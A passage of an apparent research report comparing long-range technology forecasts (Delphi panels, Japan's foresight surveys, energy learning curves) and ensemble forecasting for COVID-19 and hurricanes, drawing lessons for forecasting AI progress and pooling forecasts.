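*The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* found that, compared with academics, public-sector experts expected costs to be 14% higher and industry experts expected them to be 32% higher. Given the history of reactor costs, the industry experts, who were closest to construction, may have been more realistic.

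After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Mining has improved enormously, but companies have also had to dig less accessible coal, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Carbon dioxide has been captured commercially from industrial plants for 50 years without getting any cheaper. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, and that only a select group has had steady exponential falls.

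The parts of a single technology can also get cheaper at different rates. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that cost forecasts for electrolysis plants differ greatly depending on whether they apply one learning rate to the whole plant or separate rates to the electrolyser, the surrounding equipment and the construction work. If half of a plant's cost falls by 20% per doubling and the other half never falls, five doublings leave the total at 66% of its starting level, not the 33% that a single 20% rate would give. The part that doesn't improve limits the total reduction, as in the weak-link problem from growth economics.

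### Knowing which kind a technology is

The simplest evidence about a technology's future cost is its past cost. Cost trends tend to persist, so ten years of falling costs are a good reason to expect further declines. A technology that hardly anybody has built has too little cost history for this method.

For some technologies, researchers look at how they are made. Solar panels are small, simple and identical. A gigawatt of capacity takes about 2.5 million panels of 400 watts each, or one large reactor, so panel makers get far more practice. Each purchase of a small unit also puts less money at risk, which helps small units spread faster, according to *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*. But Way and colleagues caution that modularity explains only a small part of the differences in how fast technologies improve.

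A more promising method is to ask experts an easier question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much builders had to customise it for each site. The researchers then used the history of other technologies to convert the ratings into a range of learning rates. The resulting cost ranges overlapped the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power by 83% to 100%.

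Here experts and a model each contributed something the other lacked, whereas averaging their cost forecasts would have mixed a good estimate with a worse one. One weakness of the test is that the classification linking design to learning rates dates from 2020, when the cost histories of all three technologies were already well known. A forecast for geothermal power or small reactors would be a harder test.

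### How much of this applies to AI

AI forecasters have often assumed a slowdown that had not begun, much as energy modellers did. Cotra expected algorithmic gains to level off after two to five orders of magnitude, which amounts to a floor on cost. At the measured rate of 3.0-fold a year, algorithms would pass the lower limit in just over four years. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected algorithms to improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year and experts by 1.4 to 1.7, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5. Both fields may well have a limit on growth, but a forecaster who includes one should have evidence of where it is.

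The error formula implies that a five-year forecast extending the faster time-horizon trend from two years of data should have a range about 40% wider than one based on six years of equally noisy data. Few AI forecasts widen their ranges this way.

But solar power is unusually easy to forecast. Dollars per watt measured the same thing in 1980 as in 2020, while AI models reach the maximum score on benchmarks and METR has had to replace its tasks. Farmer and Lafond could also estimate the size of their forecast errors from dozens of technologies, whereas AI researchers have only a few short data series that tend to move together. The closest equivalents in AI to the price of a solar module are the price of computation and the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, the inputs Cotra studied least.

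Solar panels also don't design better solar panels, but AI may increasingly do the work of AI researchers. If it does, a trend fitted to the years when people did that work will underestimate the pace of progress, and energy cost data can't show by how much.

Finally, a cost curve doesn't forecast what people will do with a cheaper technology. Way and colleagues left that out on purpose, because in models where cost determines use and use determines cost, small errors grow quickly. Forecasts of AI's economic effects usually need to predict both cost and use.

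## Delphi panels and other long-range technology forecasts since 1964

Researchers could test energy forecasts against learning curves because solar panels already had a price to extrapolate. AI forecasters often have to predict when something that doesn't exist yet will arrive, such as a machine that can do any job. The closest precedents are a few large exercises that covered many fields and looked 20 to 50 years ahead. Reviewers have given forecasts of this kind success rates from 14% to 89%, and much of that range comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts.

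### The RAND study of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an experiment at RAND that many other organisations later copied, according to *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of these 82 worked for RAND or consulted for it. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, preventing war and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and a typical round brought in 14 or 15 responses per panel.

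Delphi panellists answer separately because people in a committee may defer to a famous colleague, drift towards the majority or refuse to give up an opinion they have stated in public. Each panellist sees only a summary of the answers and some of the reasons for them.

The science panel began by naming 49 inventions that the world needed and could have within 50 years. In the next round, each panellist spread a probability over the coming decades for every invention, and the organisers calculated the date by which that person gave it an even chance of existing. They then told the panel where opinions agreed and asked people who differed from the majority to explain why. In the last round, everybody saw the dissenters' reasons and answered again.

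The table shows the median date for three items, with the dates between which the middle half of the panel fell.

| Round | Curing some hereditary defects by altering genes | Widely accepted drugs that change personality | A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) | Vaguer question |
| 3 | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1995 (1985–2025) |
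| 4 | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

The gene forecast was excellent. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported the first clear success of gene therapy, in children with a severe immune deficiency. The automation panel's forecast about machines was decades too early. About three quarters of the panel gave a date of 2000 or earlier, but no machine could read a general IQ test in plain English and answer it well until the large language models of the 2020s. Today's panels have mostly made the opposite error, dating AI's abilities too late.

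Gordon and Helmer also combined the panels' forecasts into sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000. By 1984, surgeons would routinely transplant organs, satellites would carry communications worldwide, machines would translate languages and people would live on a permanent lunar base. By 2000, astronauts would have landed on Mars, and the world would have fusion power, some control over regional weather and a universal language that had grown out of automated communication. The forecasts about medicine and communications did much better than those about space and energy.

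Almost all of the automation panel expected automation to cause very serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. Most thought governments could prevent severe disruption, and rated new kinds of jobs and retraining as the best remedies. American unemployment was about 4% in 2000, lower than when the panel met.

The population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noted at the time that the middle half of the panel's forecasts all lay below an extrapolation of past growth. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have given about 6.4 billion in 2000, an error of 5%, compared with the panel's 16%. The panellists were right that growth would slow, but they expected it to slow too soon.

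### What the rounds do to a group

The interquartile range (the range that holds the middle half of the answers) typically shrank to five eighths of its original size between the first and last time Gordon and Helmer asked a question. Delphi rounds usually bring answers closer together in this way, which is easy to mistake for the answers becoming more accurate.

Suppose an invention will arrive in 30 years, and five panellists guess 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60 years. The median is 20, and the middle half of the guesses runs from 15 to 40. After seeing one another's answers, they change their guesses to 14, 18, 20, 24 and 30. The median is still ten years too early, but the middle half now runs only from 18 to 24, so the panel looks much more certain even though that range no longer includes the true date.

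A median can also move a long way without any new facts. The median forecast for personality drugs moved 67 years earlier over two rounds, but Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed. They also dropped some of the questions on which the panel disagreed most, so the narrowing they measured in the spread of forecasts leaves out cases where opinions might never have converged. They accepted that feedback puts mild, anonymous social pressure on panellists, and that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for their reasons.

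Japan's national survey shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, by Yokoo and Koshiba, found that repeating the questions made opinions converge, especially about dates. The range narrowed for about half of the topics, and the forecast date moved two or three years later for about a fifth.

In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters and AI experts argued for months and hardly changed their forecasts. One possible reason is that they already had firm views about AI, while a Delphi panellist answering dozens of questions has no strong opinion on most of them and loses little by moving towards the median. If so, convergence in a Delphi panel mainly shows how weakly the panellists held their original views.

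The width of a Delphi range shows how much the panellists' best guesses differ, not how likely the event is to fall inside the range. In the 1964 study, the range was on average about as wide as the event was distant, so for an event 30 years away it ran from about 20 to 50 years ahead. Even with a range that wide, the panellists could share an error, as they did about the IQ test.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

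In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn had helped found. The book listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn and Wiener worked with a research staff rather than a Delphi panel.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists rate 100 forecasts from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives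 for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He also considers a milder reading, that they only meant each innovation had a good chance, but they gave odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour (83%) to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so the main list must have deserved more than that. If they gave each of the 100 innovations on the main list a probability of 92.5% and 45 came true, their average Brier score is 0.47, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%.

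About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to trends in computing that were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades. Computers became more capable, which made complex uses possible, and cheaper, which let more people experiment with them. Those people's inventions then helped to keep the trends going, and nothing similar happened with hibernation.

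### Japan's national surveys

About every five years since 1971, Japan has asked thousands of experts which technologies will arrive over the next 30 years. Each survey uses two Delphi rounds. The early ones covered between 644 and 1,149 topics, from cancer treatment to traffic control. In 2009, expert panels reviewed the topics from the first five surveys. Yokoo (2011), who works for the government institute that runs the surveys, reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly.

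*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each survey about 20 years after it took place.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If a partly realised topic earns half a point, the surveys score between 39% and 53%, close to the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener. The judges used different standards, so this doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener forecast as well as 2,000 experts, nor does the 70% figure show that the experts did better.

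The reviewers were generous in counting some forecasts as partial successes. In 2009, they decided that scientists had partly developed AI that mimics the brain's thought process, which experts in 1992 had forecast for 2017. They also decided that scientists had partly explained the link between thought and the activity of neurons, nine years earlier than forecast. The forecasts were worded so loosely that almost any progress in a field could count.

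Yokoo and her colleagues also didn't compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A forecast that a technology would arrive in 1985 therefore counts as a success even if the technology arrived in 2005.

Topics in health, the environment and security did well if partial successes count. Information technology had a high share of full successes, and energy and transport had low shares of both. Yokoo's reviewers sorted the failures by cause:

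- Technical difficulty was the most common cause overall, and explained more than 75% of the failures in medicine. The experts of 1992 expected an HIV vaccine by 2003.
- Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans. Mining minerals from the deep sea is an example.
- Social problems and low demand were more common causes in the surveys of the 1970s, which asked more about society. Organ transplants in Japan stayed well below American and European levels for social reasons.
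- Rival technologies overtook some topics, particularly in communications. The experts expected a worldwide network of digital telephone lines by 2004, but a different technology made it unnecessary.

These verdicts can go out of date. The experts had expected programming by voice to arrive by 1996, and the reviewers attributed its failure to a lack of demand. In 2026, a programmer can tell an AI system aloud what code to write.

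In 1977 the experts expected that by 1993 there would be treatments that prevent cancer from spreading. Later surveys moved the date to about 2000, then to 2002–2005 and 2007–2011, and in the 2009 survey experts expected such drugs to reach general use in 2032. Because the date kept moving later, this forecast is a good candidate for a blind spot, though Yokoo doesn't trace the delays to an assumption.

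The experts also missed sudden breakthroughs. Shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the method, because a median can hide a minority that is right.

### Weapons of 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reviewed 81 forecasts for 2020 published in the 1990s. The sources included a policy report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with between four and ten of them rating each one. A technology counted as real if someone, anywhere in the world, had built and tested a complete system, sold it, or used it even experimentally.

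The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technologies averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti also report that the judges gave at least half marks to 81% of the forecasts, and that 89% pointed to research that was still active and promising. The 89% figure mostly shows that armies still want what they wanted in the 1990s.

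The evaluators removed much of the forecasts' uncertainty by leaving out vague statements and turning "X is possible if research goes well" into "X will be available by 2020". This makes scoring easier, but it discards how confident the forecasters were, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The list also includes opposite forecasts, such as one that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and another that they would not, so at least one of each pair is bound to be mostly right.

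They also didn't count important technologies that all the forecasters had missed. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may face it in battle. Albright's and Japan's reviews have the same gap, since both start from a list of predictions.

### Fourteen per cent or 76%

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a much stricter test for dates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, they counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 about 2020 would therefore pass only if the event happened between 2011 and 2029. Only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead passed, compared with about 38% of shorter ones. For the same 2020 forecast, Kott and Perconti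 would accept a technology that arrived in 1995 but reject one that arrived in 2025. At least part of the gap between the 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76%, and perhaps most of it, therefore comes from the different criteria rather than from forecasting skill.

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extrapolating trends, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Methods that gather expert opinion, as Delphi does, produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

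This is the best evidence in these reviews that method matters, but it doesn't settle whether panels or trend forecasts are better. Forecasters can use quantitative methods only where data exist, so the two methods were probably used on different questions. And experts who mostly name things that will exist someday can be right about whether those things arrive if enough time passes.

### Easier subjects or better forecasters?

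None of these reviews compared a structured panel's accuracy with that of its individual members, or of a trend line, on the same questions at 20 years. Albright, Yokoo, and Kott and Perconti all found that computing and information technology were easier to forecast than most other subjects. Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robots but could not explain why.

Albright's steady trends are one explanation. Another is that these lists consist almost entirely of things that forecasters said would happen. A reader who said yes to all 100 of Kahn and Wiener's innovations would have been right about 45 times, as often as they were. The hit rate for a field therefore depends heavily on how fast the field moved, and computing moved faster than almost anything else, though that speed didn't help forecasters who put a date on machine intelligence in 1964.

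A list that also predicts what won't happen is a better test. Kott and Perconti describe a small 1981 Delphi study of mental health care in which the panel predicted that nine developments would occur within 30 years and nine would not. It was right about 13 of the 18. A coin toss would do that well only about 5% of the time, so the panel probably had some skill. But 18 questions are very few, and there was no single expert to compare the panel with.

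Japan's institute has published predicted years for more than 4,000 topics from the first five surveys. Where it also has the answers from both rounds, it could check whether the second-round median was closer to the actual date than the first-round median. Yokoo's difficulty with dates would rule out many topics, but not those with a measurable threshold, such as a solar cell that converts 20% of sunlight into electricity. For those, a researcher could also fit a trend to the data available at the time and compare its accuracy with the panel's.

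## Epidemic and hurricane forecasts: ensembles that are scored every week

Experts in Japan's national surveys waited 20 years or more to learn whether their forecasts were right. Teams forecasting COVID-19 deaths in the United States could find out within a week or two, and hurricane forecasters find out within five days. Both groups routinely combine rival models into an ensemble and publish how it scored against each one. Their records show where ensembles work well and where they fail.

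### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started this archive of forecasts in April 2020, working with the main American public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Over 90 teams had contributed by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Some teams simulated how infections spread through a population, while others fitted curves to recent data.

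Teams could use any method, but each week they all forecast how many deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks, giving 23 quantiles for each number. If a team's 5% quantile is 100 deaths and its 95% quantile is 300, the team sees a 90% chance that the count will fall between them. The Hub announced in advance that it would treat a dataset compiled by Johns Hopkins University as the truth.

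The score for each range is its width plus a penalty if the actual number falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of a team that forecasts a 50% chance of between 40 and 60 deaths when the actual number is 30. The range is 20 wide and the penalty is four times the miss of 10, so the score is 20 + 40 = 60. A range from 25 to 45 would have scored 20. Narrow ranges therefore help a team only if they usually contain the actual number.

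Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. One was a baseline that repeated the latest week's number, with a range based on past weekly changes. Another was the Hub's ensemble of all eligible forecasts.

| Death forecasts | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 |
| Best individual model | 0.63 |
| Second-best individual model | 0.64 |
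| Middle individual model | About 0.89 |
| Baseline | 1.00 |
| Worst individual model | 3.17 |

The ensemble's error was only about 3% lower than the best model's, but about 31% lower than the middle model's. The second comparison is more relevant to somebody choosing a forecast in April 2020, when nobody knew which model would turn out best. The ensemble produced the most accurate forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

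Ensembles don't always do this well. In Europe, the ensemble of COVID-19 death forecasts beat at least three quarters of its component models in 30 of 32 countries but beat all of them in only eight, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* notes that a historical average outperformed most models and the ensemble for West Nile virus in the United States.

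Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that range were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The baseline's errors grew even faster, so 19 models beat it at four weeks and only 11 at one week.

### Median, mean or weights

The Hub combined the models' forecasts separately at each quantile. It first used the mean of their values, but switched to the median in July 2020 because a single extreme forecast can distort a mean. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's data included a large spike that officials later spread over earlier weeks, and the models' forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude.

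Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether giving more weight to recently accurate models would improve an ensemble's forecasts. They took the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and weighted them by their scores. This improved the death forecasts but made the case forecasts worse.

Reported deaths follow reported cases, so a good death model can use case counts to anticipate changes. The same two or three death models stayed among the most accurate for months, and the Hub adopted weighting for deaths in November 2021. Cases have no comparable early signal. In July 2021 only one model, Karlen-pypm, forecast the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it was the most accurate by a wide margin. It then forecast continued growth as the wave subsided, and within weeks it was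 the least accurate. The weighted ensemble had been increasing Karlen-pypm's weight just as its forecasts became inaccurate. Much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022, and that month the Hub capped any model's weight at 30%.

Later work on influenza was similarly inconclusive. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) compared weighted ensembles with the plain median over three seasons in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. Some weighted version won every season, but not consistently the same one, so the right weights were easy to choose only afterwards. A weighted median based on the previous six weeks had 9% less error than the plain median on national forecasts in 2023–24 and 8% more in 2024–25.

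An ensemble doesn't need many members. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried every combination of models from several American forecasting projects and found that all ensembles of at least four beat the baseline. Going from four models to seven improved forecasts of influenza admissions by only 2% on average, but it cut the spread in performance between ensembles by more than half. Choosing the models that had performed best as a group also worked better than choosing those with the best individual records.

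Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, found a similar pattern in European data, with the largest gains typically coming by the fourth model. They found no clear advantage for ensembles that mixed statistical models with simulations of disease spread over ensembles of one type. This result doesn't support the expectation that variety of method improves a forecast, although they had few single-type ensembles to compare. The models also drew on largely the same public data, so different methods may still have produced similar errors.

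### Where the ensemble failed

The death forecasts were generally too low when deaths were rising and too high when deaths were falling. In the ensemble's worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts, 15 of 26 other models beat it.

The case forecasts were much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of them. Only seven teams' models beat the baseline at state level. The 95% ranges, which should have contained the actual number 95% of the time, did so less than half the time as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the CDC published a set of ensemble forecasts whose ranges missed the actual numbers in most places, even one week ahead. It then stopped publishing case forecasts.

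One team, LNQ-ens1, had a better record than the ensemble on cases. It stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta took hold, so nobody knows how it would have handled a new variant.

Part of the problem was that the models shared an error. Case forecasting is largely trend extrapolation, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, so most models will miss the same turning points. Combining forecasts can also flatten a sudden change that every model predicts. Suppose three models each forecast a peak of 1,000 cases, but in three successive weeks. Each forecasts 400 cases a week before or after its peak, and 100 two weeks away from it. The median forecast is then 400 in all three weeks, with no peak.

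When only one or two models predict rapid growth, they barely affect the median. Ray and colleagues point out that discarding extreme forecasts wouldn't be safe either, because sometimes only those one or two models are right.

Some models did predict turns. In Poland, two detailed simulations correctly predicted a fall in cases, and their makers had drawn heavily on experience of how earlier Polish restrictions had worked. An Australian ensemble correctly forecast a rise in Omicron cases while the numbers were still falling, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*. The Polish case suggests that forecasting a turn requires information about its causes, which the case curve doesn't contain.

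### Hurricanes and the consensus

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues forecasts every six hours of each storm's position and wind speed from 12 hours to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult many models, including several consensus models, which combine the forecasts of other models. One type averages its members' forecasts. Another, HCCA, corrects each member's usual biases and weights it by past performance.

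The NHC measures skill as the percentage improvement over a baseline forecast that uses only the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved. For 48-hour forecasts of Atlantic storms in 2025, the average error was 190.6 nautical miles for the baseline and 53.4 for the official forecast, a skill of 72%.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that the consensus models were the best models for Atlantic storm tracks from 2023 to 2025, with about the same skill as the official forecasts. The best individual model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), had about 5% less skill at most distances. The official forecasts also changed less from one issue to the next than the consensus did, which matters to people deciding whether to evacuate.

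A single AI model did better than the consensus in 2025. The table gives average errors for the same set of Atlantic forecasts.

| Track error in 2025, nautical miles | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| Simple consensus | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| HCCA, the weighted consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
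| Official NHC forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |

Weighting models by past performance worked for hurricanes, unlike in the COVID-19 case forecasts. HCCA beat every other consensus model at every distance. This is probably because hurricane models keep the same strengths and weaknesses from one storm to the next, and forecasters have hundreds of forecasts a year from which to measure them. Even in 2025, a year with relatively few forecasts, the NHC issued 240 for the Atlantic.

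But weights based on past performance can't help much with a new model that has no track record. The NHC first used AI models in its daily work in 2025, and Google DeepMind's error at 48 hours was 21% smaller than HCCA's. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecast and every consensus model from two to five days ahead. According to NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, it was also the best model for the track of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October. The DeepMind forecast is itself an average, but it averages many runs of one system rather than the forecasts of rival models.

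This evidence covers only one season, and forecasts for the same storm overlap. The HCCA consensus was slightly ahead in the five-day Atlantic comparison, which rests on 59 forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that HCCA also did best on wind speed in the 2026 season up to 6 September, while DeepMind roughly matched the official forecasts.

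AI models may therefore be useful as part of a consensus forecast, as well as alternatives to it. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre's AI system has errors 5% to 15% lower than its physics-based model's for most variables, and is much better at predicting storm tracks. But it tends to underestimate how strong a storm will become.

Sudden change is hard to forecast here too. Storms sometimes strengthen by 30 knots or more within a day. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and official wind speed errors were 40% to 50% above their five-year average for forecasts 60 hours or more ahead. From 2023 to 2025, however, the NHC's forecasters caught more of these episodes than the models they consulted, so human judgment added something the consensus had missed.

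### What an AI forecasting hub could supply

Epidemic and hurricane forecasters have several advantages that AI forecasters mostly lack.

| | Epidemics and hurricanes | AI forecasting | Could a hub supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed quantity | Reported deaths, storm position, wind speed | Each discipline tends to forecast something different | Yes, for near-term measures |
| Quick outcomes | Hours to weeks | Months to decades | Only for near-term measures |
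| Hundreds of past cases | Thousands of scored forecasts per model | A few dozen results, which tend to rise together | Slowly |
| Models that fail for different reasons | To some extent | Rarely, judging by the LEAP panel | Only by recruiting them |

*Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that nearly two dozen forecasting projects use. An organiser specifies what quantity to forecast, how far ahead to forecast it and when each round opens. The software then checks, combines and scores the teams' submissions. Little of this process is specific to disease.

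An AI hub could ask every quarter for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon, the combined revenue of the leading companies and the share of American businesses using AI, each three, six and twelve months ahead. It could include a no-change forecast and a trend extrapolation as baselines. LEAP already surveys experts every month, but it mostly asks new questions and collects judgments. A hub would repeat the same questions and collect forecasts from models, so researchers could see whether a particular method keeps erring in the same direction.

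The hub would also have to specify in advance whose measurements it will use to score forecasts. COVID-19 researchers faced this problem when states changed their definitions of a case, and METR has already had to replace its tasks.

A useful track record would take much longer. Forecasting three quantities at three time horizons would give each team 36 scored forecasts a year, whereas the COVID-19 baseline had 15,460 in 79 weeks. With so little history, weighting teams by past accuracy would be risky. The unweighted median of at least four models would be a better start.

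Models that fail for different reasons are harder to get, because an organiser can't create them by changing the rules. An economist could forecast AI revenue from business spending, and a compute forecaster could forecast it from chip orders. Their errors would probably differ more than those of two panellists looking at the same starting figure, but Becker and colleagues' results give reason not to assume this.

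A hub could not test forecasts of transformative AI itself, and it would probably miss a sudden acceleration for the same reasons the COVID-19 ensemble missed Omicron, but it could show how much forecasters disagree. Ray and colleagues note that the COVID-19 Hub's method of combining quantiles gives a range of about average width even when the models disagree sharply. Pooling the models' whole probability distributions gives a wider range when they disagree, though a few extreme forecasts can distort it. If one team in ten expected AI research to speed up tenfold, the median would hardly move, but the pooled forecast would show about a 10% chance of it.

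## When combining disciplines helps, and when it cannot

Hurricane forecasters can average their models' forecasts because the models all predict the same quantity, the storm's position. The five approaches to AI forecast different things, so the value of combining them depends on what each one gets wrong. The table compares explicit forecasts from each approach with events up to December 2026.

| Approach | What it got right | Capability | Economic effect | Politics | Assumption behind the errors |
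|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | More compute kept producing better AI | Too slow | No separate forecast | No forecast | Algorithms would improve slowly and training runs would not get longer |
| Trend extrapolation | Task lengths kept growing exponentially | Mostly too slow | Revenue too low | Too much government action, too soon | Growth would drift back to its old rate |
| Growth economics | No large effect on GDP or jobs yet | Too slow | Acemoglu probably too low, explosive growth untested | Mostly left out | AI would stay near its 2023 level, or would soon remove every bottleneck |
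| Sociotechnical studies | Firms have adopted AI slowly | Too slow | Close so far | Left open on purpose | Obstacles outside the laboratory matter far more than capability |
| Security studies | AI helps attackers find software flaws | Too slow on hacking | No forecast | Too much election interference, too much focus on states | People would do whatever became possible, and expertise would stay scarce |

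All five approaches mostly predicted slower progress in AI capabilities than occurred, so a pooled forecast would also have been too slow. AI 2027 was one of the few exceptions, predicting that coding benchmarks would rise faster in 2025 than they did.

Combining disciplines looks more promising for political forecasts. A panel of security analysts and sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan might have issued a milder warning about deepfakes in the 2024 elections.

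Forecasts of AI's economic effects may err in opposite directions, since Acemoglu's estimate looks too low and the explosive-growth models may prove too high. But the result of combining them depends heavily on how a forecaster averages them. Published forecasts of AI's contribution to growth range from about 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The arithmetic mean of those two numbers is 15 points, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.4.

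### What averaging can do

For any set of forecasts of the same quantity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. Because it can't be negative, the squared error of the mean forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and Todd expected $225 billion for the leading companies. Suppose that both were forecasting the same total and that it comes to $150 billion. The forecasts are wrong by 60 and 75, so their average squared error is 4,612.5. Their mean is 157.5, and each is 67.5 away from it, so their spread is 67.5 squared, or 4,556.25. The mean is wrong by 7.5, and its squared error is 56.25, which equals the average squared error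 minus the spread.

A simple average of two forecasts is more accurate than the better one only if the truth lies between them and the worse forecast's error is less than three times the better one's. If one forecast is 10 too low and the other is 40 too high, their average is 15 too high, which is less accurate than the first forecast alone.

Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose a shared assumption makes every panellist's forecast 10 points too low, and each panellist also makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. One panellist's expected squared error is 200, with 100 from the shared error and 100 from the independent one. Averaging ten panellists reduces the total to 110, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 101, but adding more panellists cannot bring it below the 100 that comes from the shared error.

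AI forecasters show both effects. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 70 of them into 16 overlapping groups and found the most accurate forecaster in each. It then tested pairs of weaker forecasters, using separate questions to set each member's weight. In 11 groups a weaker pair matched or beat the best single forecaster, and in all 16 a pair came within 5% of its Brier score. Each group had about 70 possible pairs on average, so some of the winning pairs may have been lucky. Adding more models did not consistently help, which fits the Metaculus tournament, where a pool of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten.

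### Pooling the olympiad forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win one by then. The table shows the probabilities that different ways of pooling the forecasts would have produced.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 |
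| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Mean of the two | 5.5% | 0.894 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.5% | 0.912 |
| Geometric mean, extremised by 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.980 |

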